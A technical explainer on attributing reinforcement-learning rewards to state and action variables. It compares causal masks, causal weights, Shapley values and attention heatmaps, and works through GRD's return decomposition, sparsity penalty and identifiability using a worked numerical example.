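# Attributing reinforcement learning rewards to individual state and action variables: heatmaps, state decomposition and action separation

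## What is attributed, and what the colours of a heatmap can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a single number that measures how well the step went. Over many steps it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward.

The state and the action usually consist of many numbers. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot and a standard test in the field, the agent observes 111 state variables, such as joint angles and velocities. It responds with 8 action variables, one torque for each motor, and receives a single reward. In *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) count 84 state variables that the task does not use, so most of the 111 have nothing to do with the reward.

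Reward attribution assigns each state or action variable a share of the reward or an effect on it. Researchers often show the result as a heatmap, a grid in which each cell stands for a variable, a time step or a pixel, and the cell's colour shows the attributed quantity. They also use bar charts and curves over time. The attributed quantities differ a great deal from paper to paper, although the pictures look much alike.

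A designer whose robot has learned to hop on one leg may use a heatmap to see which variables the reward for hopping comes from. Researchers also use attributions inside the training algorithm to speed up learning. *ACE* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2024) makes the agent experiment more with the action variables that have a large effect on the reward. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) swaps irrelevant state variables between recorded steps to create extra training data. *Causal Policy Gradient for Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation* (2023) trains a robot controller by updating each action variable only from the parts of the reward that it can affect, because the other parts only add noise.

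Other users must approve or supervise an agent and want to check what earns it reward. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, ask whether an operator should entrust a nuclear fusion reactor to an agent whose decisions the operator cannot understand. Supervisors and learning algorithms can tolerate different errors. A few wrongly included variables may do a learning algorithm very little harm, but a picture that includes them gives a supervisor false information about the reward.

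### States and actions made of several variables

Most of this work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of an agent in an environment. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

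In a factored MDP, the state and the action each consist of several variables, s = (s1, …, sn) and a = (a1, …, ak). *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) illustrates this with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two places. Three state variables record the cleaner's position, whether place 1 is clean, and whether place 2 is clean. A single action variable takes the value Left, Right or Suck. Splitting the state this way lets us identify what each variable depends on. For example, whether place 1 will be clean at the next step depends on the cleaner's position, the action and whether place 1 is clean now, but not on whether place 2 is clean.

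Every attribution depends on how people chose to split the state into variables. If x and y coordinates describe a robot's location, a reward for progress along x is attributed to x alone. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same reward is attributed equally to both coordinates. When the agent has only a camera image, the variables are pixels, and a single pixel means little on its own.

### Reward, return, value and choice of action

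People who attribute "the reward" often mean something else. The reward is the number the agent receives at one step. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some point on, G = r1 + γ·r2 + γ²·r3 + … The value of a state is the expected return from it under the agent's current behaviour, and agents usually work with a learned estimate of it. An attribution can also concern the agent's choice of action, for example which state variables made it turn left.

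Reward and return differ because actions have delayed effects. Suppose the vacuum cleaner earns a point whenever it removes dirt. Moving Right earns nothing at that step, but it may be why the vacuum cleaner earns a point one step later. Yu and colleagues trace such effects by building causal chains from an action, through the state variables it changes, to the rewards that follow. They also object to using saliency maps, which are borrowed from image analysis and highlight the inputs that most affect a network's output. They argue that these maps were not designed for sequences of decisions and handle dependencies over time poorly.

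Beechey and colleagues use the example of a road sign to distinguish the other targets, which they call behaviour, outcomes and predictions. An outcome can be an immediate reward, but they work with the expected return. In the example, a self-driving vehicle reaches a junction where a sign points right and reads 10 miles. Both turnings lead to the destination by routes of equal length. Each action carries a penalty of 1 and arrival gives a reward of 10, so the expected return is 8 whichever way the vehicle turns. The state has two variables, the direction and the distance on the sign. The attribution uses Shapley values, which give each variable its average contribution over all orders in which the variables could be revealed.

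Direction and distance each get +0.25 for the choice to turn right. Either one is enough to identify the junction on this vehicle's route, and so the correct turn, so they split the rise in probability from 0.5 to 1. Each gets 0 for the expected return, because a wrong turn would not have lowered it. Each gets −0.25 for the estimated value, because the average estimate along the route is 8.5, the estimate at this junction is 8, and either variable is enough to identify the junction. A reward attribution would also give both variables 0, because the immediate reward is −1 whatever the sign shows. All of these numbers describe one agent in one state. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work with Shapley values often left the target ambiguous, and that none of it explained outcomes.

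Methods that learn a causal mask attribute the reward of a single step. This task is easier because only the current state and action matter, but the result is narrower. A variable that doesn't directly affect any reward can still determine the return by changing other variables that do. Zhang and colleagues account for this when choosing what the agent should observe by keeping every state variable that affects the reward, either directly or through later states.

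### The masked reward equation and a running example

Zhang and colleagues, Ji and colleagues and Cao and colleagues all write the reward function in nearly the same form:

`r = g(mask_s * s, mask_a * a, noise)`

The state mask has one entry for each state variable, the action mask has one for each action variable, and the star multiplies entry by entry. In the basic version every entry is 0 or 1. A 1 passes the variable on to the function g, while a 0 replaces it with a constant zero, so that g cannot depend on it. The reward is therefore a function of chance and the state and action variables that the masks keep. This function can take any form, such as a weighted sum, a product or a neural network, and the masks don't show which.

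A mask also describes the task as a whole. A gripper's force may matter only while the robot is holding something, but its mask entry is 1 at every step.

The papers share a notation but disagree about what a mask contains. For Zhang and colleagues, the entries are zeros and ones, and their method, Generative Return Decomposition, estimates the probability that each entry is 1. Ji and colleagues put real numbers in the same place in the equation. According to a footnote in their paper, 0 means no edge and any other number c means a causal effect of size c. Cao and colleagues also allow real numbers in what they call a causal mask, and they count a state variable as irrelevant if its entry falls below a fixed threshold. In this report, "causal mask" means only the list of zeros and ones, and the real-valued version is called "causal weights".

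A small invented example, with answers that anyone can check by hand, shows what the difference amounts to. Let the reward be

`r = 3*s1 + a1 - a2^2 + noise`

The state variable s1 and the action variable a1 each follow a standard normal distribution. The state variable s2 is a copy of s1 with added noise of variance 0.25, like a second, slightly worse sensor for the same quantity, and it never enters the reward. The action variable a2 is normal with variance 1 and mean m, the agent's current habit. The reward noise has variance 1. All of these quantities are independent except s1 and s2, which are correlated.

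The true masks are (1, 0) for the state and (1, 1) for the actions. The squared term imitates the control cost in Ant and similar tasks, where the reward function subtracts the sum of the squared action variables. When m is 0, the reward has a variance of 13, of which s1 contributes 9, a2 contributes 2, and a1 and the noise contribute 1 each. The masks do not show these differences, because s1, a1 and a2 all have the entry 1.

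### Parents, interventions and two assumptions

A causal graph represents each variable as a node and each direct influence as an arrow, or edge. The variables with arrows into the reward are its parents, so a causal mask records the reward's parents in zeros and ones. In the example, the parents are s1, a1 and a2, and another arrow runs from s1 to s2.

Correlation alone would not recover this graph. In observed data, s2 is an excellent predictor of the reward. Where s2 is one unit higher, the reward is on average 2.4 higher, because a high s2 usually goes with a high s1. An intervention instead sets a variable from outside. If we tamper with the second sensor so that s2 rises by one unit, the reward does not change.

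*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) calls these two activities seeing and doing. It adds a further level, imagining, for questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, such as whether the hard braking prevented an accident, and it places explanation on that level. A causal mask does not provide this kind of explanation, because it describes what the reward function uses but not why a particular episode went well.

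An agent that tries random actions is already intervening on its action variables. It can rarely set state variables, such as a joint angle or an object's position, at will. The analyst must therefore work from records of how they happened to vary, which makes it harder to attribute reward to them.

The danger in such records is a confounder, a variable that influences both a candidate cause and the reward. In the example, s1 influences both s2 and the reward. While the records include s1, the analyst can compare steps with the same s1 and see that s2 makes no difference to the reward. If the records omit s1, it becomes an unobserved confounder. s2 is then the best available clue to the reward, and any test on the remaining data will wrongly identify it as a parent of the reward. Zhang and colleagues and Ji and colleagues both assume that there are no unobserved confounders.

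With complete records, one criterion is enough to find the reward's parents. A variable has an arrow into the reward exactly when it still carries information about the reward given all the other state and action variables. Ji and colleagues state this criterion for action variables, and Cao and colleagues extend it to state variables. The criterion rests on two assumptions.

The Markov condition requires the arrows to account for all the dependence in the data. So if the reward still depends on a variable once the others are known, an arrow must run from that variable to the reward.

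The faithfulness assumption covers the opposite direction by ruling out effects that cancel so exactly that they hide a real dependence. Suppose the agent in the example chose a1 as −3 times s1 plus some randomness. A rise of 1 in s1 would then raise the reward by 3 directly and lower it by 3 through a1, so a plot of the reward against s1 would be flat. Holding a1 fixed reveals the dependence again, which is one reason the criterion takes account of all the other variables.

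That does not always help. If s2 were an exact copy of s1, with no added noise, neither would add any information about the reward once the other was known. The criterion would find neither of them, and the largest influence on the reward would be missing from the map. The theory excludes exact copies because they violate the faithfulness assumption. Close copies satisfy it, but telling them apart can take a great deal of data, and the guarantee that Ji and colleagues prove holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

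### What a cell can show

The axes of a heatmap vary as much as its colours. Zhang and colleagues put variables along the axes and print separate panels for successive stages of training; a darker cell means the corresponding edge is more likely to exist. Ji and colleagues plot causal weights as curves over training steps. In *RUDDER* (2018), a method for tasks with delayed rewards, the axis is the steps of an episode, and the value at each step is the change in predicted return from the previous step. For agents that play from a screen, the cells are often pixels. The matrix in *Causal Policy Gradient for Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation* sets action variables against reward terms, the named parts that add up to the reward. A recent extension to groups of agents, *A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues,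 2026), also has to divide a team's reward among its members.

The table lists the main meanings a colour can have. Its last column gives the entry for a2 in the running example at a step where m = 0 and the agent chooses a2 = 2.

| Colour stands for | A blank (zero) cell means | Usual axes | Entry for a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge probability | The variable probably does not enter the reward function | Variables, with panels for training steps | Near 1, given enough data |
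| Signed causal weight, from a linear model | No straight-line effect in the current data | Variables against training steps | 0 |
| Conditional mutual information | The variable adds nothing to the prediction once the others are known | Variables against variables | Above 0 |
| Shapley share of this step's reward | No contribution at this step, compared with the average | Variables, board squares or pixels | −3 |
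| Attention mask or weight | The network gave this input little weight | Variables or pixels | Depends on the trained network |
| Redistributed reward | The predicted return did not change at this step | Steps of an episode | None: one number covers the whole step |

The weight of 0 is correct as the slope of the best straight line through the data. With m = 0, the agent chooses positive and negative values of a2 equally often and the penalty is the same on both sides, so the line is flat. In general, the slope is −2m. If the agent's behaviour shifts to m = 2, the weight becomes −4 even though the reward function is unchanged. An edge probability can also change during training, but it changes because more data reduces the uncertainty about a fixed fact.

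The Shapley share of −3 applies to a single step. The term is −4 when a2 = 2 and −1 on average, and the share is the difference. At a step with a2 = 1, the share would be 0 and the cell would be blank.

Attention weights have the loosest connection to the reward. In Yu and colleagues' model, they indicate how much a predicted variable depends on each state variable under a given action. They are positive and, together with the action's weight, add up to 1, so one weight can increase only if another decreases. They don't show the direction of an effect and aren't measured in units of reward.

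Two heatmaps of the same agent can therefore disagree without either being wrong, even when the method, variables and state are the same. Beechey and colleagues show a game of noughts and crosses in which the agent must mark the bottom-centre square or lose. One map attributes the expected return, by calculating how the return would change if the agent could not see some of the squares when it moved. The opponent's two marks come out strongest because they prompt the agent to block. The other map attributes the estimated value, and it is blank on all nine squares. Against a perfect opponent this agent draws from every position it reaches, so the estimate is always 0 and no square helps to predict it.

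Attributions can also disagree because they treat unknown variables differently. Shapley values require a prediction from incomplete information, and there are two common ways to fill in the missing values. The conditional approach infers them from the variables that are present. In the running example, s2 then receives a share of the reward because it helps to infer s1. The marginal approach draws the missing variables without regard to the others. It gives s2 exactly 0, but only by evaluating combinations such as s1 = 2 with s2 = −2, which practically never occur. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional approach, arguing that an agent's response to an impossible state has no clear interpretation. That reason is weaker for a reward function whose formula applies to any input, and someone who wants to know whether the formula uses s2 needs the marginal approach.

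## Learning which variables feed a reward that is seen only as a total

To test whether a variable adds information about the reward, an analyst needs to know the reward at every step. Often the data contain only one value for a long sequence of decisions, such as a game's final score or whether a patient recovered. Zhang and colleagues built Generative Return Decomposition (GRD) for this situation. GRD takes the states and actions of complete episodes, with one return per episode, and learns an estimated reward for every step, along with causal masks that show which state and action variables feed that reward.

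Their main experiments use eight simulated robot tasks, including Ant. The simulator computes a reward at each step, but the agent receives only the sum of these rewards when the episode ends, after up to 1,000 steps. This setup is artificial, but it lets the researchers compare the estimated step rewards with the real ones.

### How GRD turns one return into many rewards

GRD keeps an edge probability for every arrow that its causal graph allows. Arrows can run from a state or action variable to the reward, or from a state or action variable to a state variable at the next step. Ant has 13,328 possible edges, of which only 119 lead to the reward. Two trainable scores determine the probability of each edge:

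`P(edge) = exp(score_present) / (exp(score_present) + exp(score_absent))`

The scores take no input from the current state, so the same probabilities apply at every step of every episode.

Neural networks learn by following slopes, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the error. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful slopes, because a small change in a score usually leaves the mask as it was. GRD therefore uses a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the two scores and sets the mask entry to 1 or 0 depending on which score is larger. An edge with probability 0.8 is then present in about eight draws out of ten. To compute slopes, the technique replaces the hard choice with a smooth approximation. When the agent acts or improves its policy (its rule for choosing actions), GRD drops the noise and keeps every edge with a probability of at least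 0.5.

The masked variables go into two networks. The reward network predicts the reward of the step, and the dynamics network predicts each state variable at the next step as a mixture of three normal distributions. GRD uses the dynamics network only to learn which state variables influence one another, not to plan ahead.

Three losses train the model. The reward loss compares the predicted rewards, written r̂, with the return G:

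`L_reward = (G - (r̂1 + γ*r̂2 + γ^2*r̂3 + ...))^2`

In the experiments, γ is 1, so the term in brackets is a plain sum. Each update uses four episodes, so the predictions for up to 4,000 steps rely on only four known returns.

The dynamics loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the next state that actually occurred:

`L_dynamics = -(sum over i of log P(next s_i | variables kept for s_i))`

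The third loss is a sparsity penalty, which pushes edge probabilities down:

`L_sparsity = λ1*(sum of log P(state-to-reward edges)) + λ2*(sum of log P(action-to-reward edges)) + ...`

Further terms of the same form penalize edges into the next state. The weights λ set the strength of the penalty for each kind of edge. Without a penalty, useless edges could remain indefinitely, because the reward network can learn to ignore an input that the mask lets through.

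Because the penalty is logarithmic, it lowers an edge's scores with a strength of λ(1 − p), where p is the edge's probability. That strength is 0.9λ at a probability of 0.1, but only 0.01λ at 0.99. Doubtful edges therefore lose probability while well-supported edges barely change, and the heatmap's cells move towards clearly light or clearly dark. Some of that contrast comes from the penalty rather than from growing evidence.

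### A smaller state for the policy

GRD also uses the masks to select a compact state for the policy, which contains the variables that affect the reward directly or through other variables.

Zhang and colleagues define this set recursively, so that a variable belongs if it influences any variable already in the set. However, their formula and the rule on their presentation slides go back only one step from the reward's parents. If battery charge affects motor speed, motor speed affects forward speed, and forward speed affects the reward, the recursive definition keeps all three variables, but the formula drops battery charge. A policy that follows the formula could therefore miss a slow but important influence.

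The policy then trains on the predicted rewards in place of the missing real ones. GRD updates the model and the policy in the same loop, so as the policy improves it produces new kinds of episodes, which change the masks.

On all eight tasks, GRD earned higher returns with the compact state than with the full state. It also beat the methods it was compared with. One of them, IRCR, gives every step of an episode the same share of the return. Another, from *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021), also fits predicted rewards to the return, but it estimates their sum from a random sample of steps and has no mask. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, GRD reached about 15,000 and the best of these methods reached 12,500. On Ant, GRD reached about 6,500 and the best of the others about 6,000.

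Higher returns show that the predicted rewards are useful for learning, but they are weak evidence about the masks, since a policy can do well even if the mask keeps several unnecessary variables. The plots of predicted and real step rewards in Ant are more direct evidence, and the two curves follow each other closely after a million steps. But even a perfect match would not show that the mask is correct. In the running example, the predictions could be perfect even if the mask wrongly kept s2, because the reward network could give s2 no influence.

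### The Ant heatmaps

Zhang and colleagues show Ant's edge probabilities after 10,000, 500,000 and 1,000,000 steps of experience. The panels stop at state variable 54, so they cover the 27 variables that the task uses and the first 27 of the 84 that it doesn't.

At the first snapshot, GRD already classifies about 75% of the state-to-reward edges, 70% of the action-to-state edges and 98% of the state-to-state edges as absent. These figures are close to what we should expect, because 76% of the state variables are unused, and 94% of possible state-to-state edges start or end at an unused variable.

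The paper lists a length of 376 for these masks, but Ant has 111 state variables. Elsewhere, the paper lists 376 state variables for HumanoidStandup, another of the eight tasks. The passage on the masks also lists 8 action variables, which is correct for Ant, so the 376 is probably a mistake and the percentages probably describe Ant.

As training goes on, the colours become more distinct and more edges disappear, but all eight action-to-reward edges stay dark. This agrees with Ant's control cost, which applies to every motor. GRD's reward network, unlike a linear weight, can represent the squared terms in that cost.

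Some errors remain in the state-to-state panel, where dark cells link used variables to unused ones at the next step. These errors don't harm the policy, because the unused variables have no edge to the reward and stay out of the compact state. However, they would mislead anyone who used the panel to understand how the robot works.

How many of the other cells can we check? Gymnasium's *Ant*, the documentation of the environment, gives the reward in its current version as

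`bonus for staying upright + forward speed - 0.5*(sum of squared torques) - 0.0005*(sum of squared contact forces)`

Forward speed here is the distance the torso moves during a step divided by the step's duration. By default, the agent doesn't observe the torso's forward position. The distance depends mainly on the current velocity, but joint angles and torques also affect it during the step. So we can't determine from the formula which of the 27 used variables should have an edge to the reward. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for Swimmer, a simple swimming robot. GRD linked all of Swimmer's state variables to the reward, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that any movement of the body may change the robot's position.

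So we know the correct shade for only two parts of the Ant heatmap, the 84 state cells that should be light and the 8 action cells that should be dark. The action cells were an easy test because the published settings for Ant set λ2 to 0. Without this penalty, training doesn't steadily push action edges towards zero, so the heatmap might have looked the same even if one of the motors had no effect on the reward.

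### Unused variables that may never have moved

The 84 unused variables are contact forces, the external forces and torques on the robot's body parts. Gymnasium warns that in Ant-v3 and earlier versions, these forces can always be 0 with newer releases of the software that connects Ant to MuJoCo, its physics simulator. In *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, JamesKCS (2022) reports that all 84 variables stayed at zero during ten million steps of random actions with MuJoCo 2.1.0. In a run of a million steps with the older MuJoCo 1.5, 54 of them varied between −1 and 1, while 30 stayed at zero.

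Zhang and colleagues used Ant-v2 and don't state their MuJoCo version. There are two possibilities, and neither makes the heatmap a demanding test passed.

If the forces were always zero, they were trivial to exclude. Multiplying zero by a mask value of 0 or 1 gives the same predicted reward, so the reward loss has no influence on the edge. Only the penalty acts on it, pushing it down. Adam, the optimiser that GRD uses, scales each parameter's updates according to its recent gradients, so even a tiny penalty can work quickly when the reward loss doesn't oppose it. This would explain why so many edges had gone after 10,000 steps. Those steps contain ten full-length episodes, or somewhat more if the robot falls early, and so few returns could hardly reveal which of 111 variables matter.

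If the forces did vary, they affected the reward through the contact cost, and a correct mask would include at least the 54 variables that moved. Users had already noted in GitHub's *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that the reward differs between simulator versions for this reason. The omission would be small in practice, because with each force between −1 and 1, 54 of them can lower the reward by at most 0.027 per step, compared with a bonus of 1 for staying upright.

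The first possibility fits the paper's own description of the variables better. It also changes the meaning of the noise test, in which Zhang and colleagues tested trained Ant policies with random noise added to the 84 variables, at a standard deviation of up to 1. GRD's returns stayed level while those of the other methods fell. GRD's policy never receives these variables, so noise in them cannot affect it. A policy without a mask has connections from all 111 inputs. If an input was zero throughout training, its connections keep their random starting values, and noise then passes through them. GRD's compact state protects against this, but deleting every variable that never changes would too.

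A harder test would use variables that move and look relevant but have no influence, as s2 does in the running example.

### What the sparsity penalty changes

Zhang and colleagues varied the state-to-reward penalty λ1 in Swimmer, which has only eight state variables. They report the return with its standard deviation, and the share of state variables that the mask keeps. They call this share "sparsity", although a higher value means that the mask keeps more variables. The table shows three of their six time points, with the share in brackets.

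| λ1 | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87 ± 41 (0.77) | 131 ± 55 (0.80) | 159 ± 25 (0.78) |
| 0.000003 | 182 ± 103 (0.72) | 217 ± 100 (0.68) | 220 ± 102 (0.50) |
| 0.000005 | 130 ± 103 (0.56) | 286 ± 77 (0.77) | 262 ± 94 (0.66) |
| 0.00005 | 118 ± 100 (0.46) | 141 ± 96 (0.25) | 158 ± 90 (0.17) |

They conclude that a mask with too few variables misses the agent's real goal, while one with too many distracts the agent. The returns in the last column loosely fit this. The two moderate penalties give the best returns, and the extremes do about equally badly, with returns of 159 for 78% of the variables and 158 for 17%.

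The middle column does not fit this pattern. At 500,000 steps, the masks without a penalty keep 0.80 of the variables and those with λ1 = 0.000005 keep 0.77, an average difference of about a quarter of one variable. Yet the returns are 131 and 286, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance even with only five runs per setting. The share of variables kept therefore cannot explain the returns by itself.

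The table doesn't show which variables each mask keeps, and two masks of the same size can keep different ones. The runs also have different histories. With λ1 = 0.000005, the mask kept just 0.56 of the variables at 100,000 steps and grew later, so the agent gathered its early experience under different predicted rewards. A stronger penalty also doesn't always give a smaller mask. In the last two columns, 0.000005 keeps more variables than 0.000003.

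This matters to anyone who reads the heatmap as an explanation, because the researcher chooses the penalty, usually because it gives good returns. In Swimmer, changing the penalty moves the final share from 0.78 to 0.17 while the true reward function stays the same. The main Swimmer runs used yet another value, 0.0000001, and the mask from that model kept every state variable.

### Many reward sequences fit the same return

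If an episode has two steps and a return of 3, the rewards may have been 1 and 2, 3 and 0, or 100 and −97. The reward loss is zero for all of them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls it partial identifiability when several rewards fit the feedback equally well, and calls the set of all these rewards the feasible set.

GRD shrinks this set by assuming that one fixed reward function g applies at every step. For example, if the state is a lamp that is off at the first step and on at the second, and the return is 3, then g(off) + g(on) = 3. If the lamp is on at both steps of another episode and the return is 4, then g(on) = 2 and g(off) = 1, so every step reward is known.

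Both the fixed reward function and the second episode are necessary. If the first and second steps had different reward functions, we could add 5 to every first reward and subtract 5 from every second one without changing any return. If the lamp were off once and on once in every episode, we couldn't learn how to divide the 3, however many episodes we collected.

Zhang and colleagues state as a proposition that the masks, the reward function and the step rewards are identifiable. They assume the Markov condition and faithfulness. They also assume that the reward function and the causal graph never change, that there are no hidden confounders, and that variables don't influence one another within a step. Their proof also requires additive random noise in the reward.

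The proof treats the reward function as a weighted sum of known building blocks. In the running example, the blocks could be s1, a1 and the square of a2, with weights 3, 1 and −1. Adding up all the steps of an episode gives

`G = 3*(total of s1) + 1*(total of a1) - 1*(total of a2^2) + noise`

This is an ordinary regression in which each episode is one data point. Zhang and colleagues solve it with ridge regression, a form of least squares that also penalises large weights. A building block with a weight of zero has no influence on the reward, so the weights also give the mask.

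Ridge regression always produces exactly one answer, even when the data allow many, so it can assign the wrong rewards. Suppose the lamp is off once and on once in every episode, and the true rewards for these states are 1 and 2. The method assigns about 1.5 to each state, because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares. Recovering the true rewards also requires the episode totals to vary enough that no block's total is a fixed combination of the others. The proposition doesn't list this condition. We could read the faithfulness assumption as ruling out exact combinations, but nearly exact ones cause similar trouble whenever the number of episodes is limited.

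Summing rewards over an episode also creates a new way for effects to cancel. Suppose a delivery robot starts and ends every episode at its base, earns 1 for each metre forward and loses 1 for each metre back. Its velocity determines the reward at every step, but the total is always 0. The faithfulness assumption excludes this case from the theory, even though it is an ordinary one.

Cao and colleagues prove that their masks are identifiable under similar assumptions, but their agent observes the reward at each step, so they can test a variable against recorded rewards. GRD only predicts those rewards, so the same test would examine its reward network, which may not match the task.

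In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) work out how much more data is needed when step rewards are missing. They study learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes, and their algorithm fits step rewards to the return with the same squared loss as GRD. For episodes of H steps, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best policy grows as H⁴/ε², so doubling the episode length requires 16 times as many episodes. They prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. This is a factor of H more episodes than would be needed if every step reward were recorded. The hardest case has only two actions and no randomness in the transitions, so the extra factor comes entirely from seeing the rewards only as a total.

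The result depends on coverage, meaning that the recorded behaviour must visit the states and actions of the best policy often enough. It concerns the quality of the policy, and finding the correct mask may take more data because different masks can support the same behaviour.

Ren and Xie also show that learning can take far more episodes when the return is not a sum of step rewards. If the outcome is 1 when every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, the number of episodes needed can grow as 2 to the power H, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about a million. GRD's robot tasks avoid this problem because the researchers constructed each return by adding up step rewards. A record of whether a patient recovered may not be such a sum.

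Some later researchers have given up on recovering the true rewards. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) describes this as infeasible with current methods and allows its step rewards to add up to any number. GRD's close match to the true rewards in Ant is evidence against so general a claim, at least for tasks where the return is a sum and the agent observes nearly everything that determines the reward. If the step rewards don't have to add up to the return, each one is no longer a share of it, though it can still be a good training signal.

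### Changing rewards, hidden causes and variables without names

Zhang and colleagues name four limits of GRD. The reward function and the causal graph must both stay the same, hidden confounders may make the method fail, and they have not worked out the case where the agent observes only part of the state. Later work has addressed these limits separately, and mostly for agents that observe the reward at each step.

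*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) handles rewards that change between tasks by giving each task its own change factors, which are learned quantities that shift the reward function or the dynamics. It proves conditions under which these factors can be identified from the data, but the proof uses the reward of each step. If only the total were seen, a change in the reward function mid-episode would bring back the two-step problem, because a gain in one part of the episode could offset a loss in the other. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, says that current methods still assume fixed causal mechanisms, and it lists hidden confounders and partial observation among the open problems.

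Hidden confounders are most dangerous in records of other people's decisions. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a shop's inventory, where the manager's mistakes and uncertain customer demand may affect the results without appearing in the data. Suppose the manager orders more stock after noticing that a festival is coming. The records will then show large orders alongside high profits, and a reward model will credit the orders with profits that came from the festival. An agent that copied the large orders in an ordinary week would earn less than the model predicted. The risk is lower for GRD's robots because each agent chooses its own actions from the state variables it receives, but a state variable missing from the records can still cause errors.

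*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) partly addresses this problem. It uses proxy variables, which are observed quantities related to the hidden ones, to derive a reward model that can be identified from observational records. In the shop, hotel bookings might serve as a proxy for the festival. The method doesn't split a return into step rewards, so it still has to be combined with one that does.

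Other successors keep the hidden step rewards but change the model's output. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each step's reward. When many reward sequences fit the same total, the standard deviation shows how uncertain the division is, which a single curve would not. Zhang and colleagues allow a team's reward to be a non-linear mixture of the individual agents' rewards, whereas simpler methods assume a sum.

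*Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) criticizes GRD's masks as hard to interpret. A dark cell for state variable 14, for example, means little to most people. The paper replaces the learned mask with program code written by a language model, GPT-4o, which receives a description of the task and the meaning of each state variable. GPT-4o writes several functions that turn the state and action into a short list of named factors, such as cost or efficiency, and then combines these functions into an improved one. The system runs this function on random states and returns any error messages to GPT-4o until the code works. A network trained with the same loss as GRD then converts the factors into step rewards.

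The result is easier to read, but the choice of variables now depends on the language model's assumptions about the task. The check on random states confirms that the code runs, but not that it uses the right factors. If the code leaves out an important variable, the reward network can't recover it. Qu and colleagues report that on some tasks, agents trained with these rewards did better than agents trained with the real step rewards, so we can't judge from an agent's success whether the estimated rewards match the real ones.

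In applied work, researchers may prefer to draw the causal graph themselves. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) concerns a system that sends people suggestions to be active. Twelve decisions within a week share one weekly outcome, so the problem has the same form as a robot's episode but with far fewer steps. The researchers start from a hypothesised graph in which a suggestion affects how people expect to feel and how much they move, and these in turn affect the weekly outcome. They divide the outcome among the twelve decisions using the state before each decision and the feelings and activity recorded after it. These intermediate measurements provide evidence beyond the weekly total. However, if the graph omits a real pathway, the method will assign that pathway's effect to the wrong decisions, and the mistake may not be detectable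 from the weekly totals alone.

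## Separating the effect of each action variable by leaving it out

GRD has to learn the step rewards and the mask together, and its sparsity penalty affects which variables the mask keeps. When the reward is observed at every step, we can measure a variable's effect more directly by predicting the reward with and without it and comparing the errors.

A single predictor learns to estimate the reward from all the state and action variables, and also to cope when one of them is hidden. The score of a variable such as a1 is the average loss in accuracy from hiding it:

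`score(a1) = average of [log p(r | all variables) - log p(r | all variables except a1)]`

Here p is the probability density the predictor gave to the actual reward, so a better predictor has a higher p. The score estimates the conditional mutual information between a1 and the reward, so it quantifies the criterion for the reward's parents. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

A variable can predict the reward well and still score 0, like s2 in the running example. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a light that shows the state of a door on which the reward depends. If the predictor receives the state of the door as an input, hiding the light doesn't make its predictions worse. An agent that had learned to rely on the light could fail badly when the light stopped working.

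### Scores in the running example

In the running example, the reward is `r = 3*s1 + a1 - a2^2 + noise`, and s2 is a noisy copy of s1. Suppose the predictor is perfect and m, the mean of a2, is 0. When the unexplained part of the reward is normally distributed, the score depends only on its variance:

`score = 0.5 * ln(variance left without the variable / variance left with it)`

When every variable is known, only the noise is left, and its variance is 1. Hiding a1 raises the variance to 2, so a1's score is 0.5·ln 2 = 0.35 nats.

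| Hidden variable | Other recorded variables | Variance left with it | Variance left without it | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | s1, s2, a2 | 1 | 2 | 0.35 |
| a2 | s1, s2, a1 | 1 | 3 | 0.43 |
| s1 | a1, a2 | 1 | 10 | 1.15 |
| s1 | s2, a1, a2 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.51 |
| s2 | s1, a1, a2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| s2 | a1, a2 | 2.8 | 10 | 0.64 |

The test detects a2, whose linear causal weight is 0. The squared term isn't normally distributed, so the variance formula would give a score of 0.55, which is too high. Numerical integration gives about 0.43.

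The two rows for s1 are a bigger problem for reading the score as the size of an effect. A rise of 1 in s1 always raises the reward by 3, but recording the second sensor cuts the score of s1 from 1.15 to 0.51. When s1 is hidden, it can still be estimated well from s2, and the variance left over is only 9·0.2 + 1 = 2.8. The missing 0.64 nats are information that the two sensors share. This information counts toward neither score, because either sensor can supply it when the other is left out. If s1 is missing from the records, s2 scores the full 0.64, despite having no effect on the reward.

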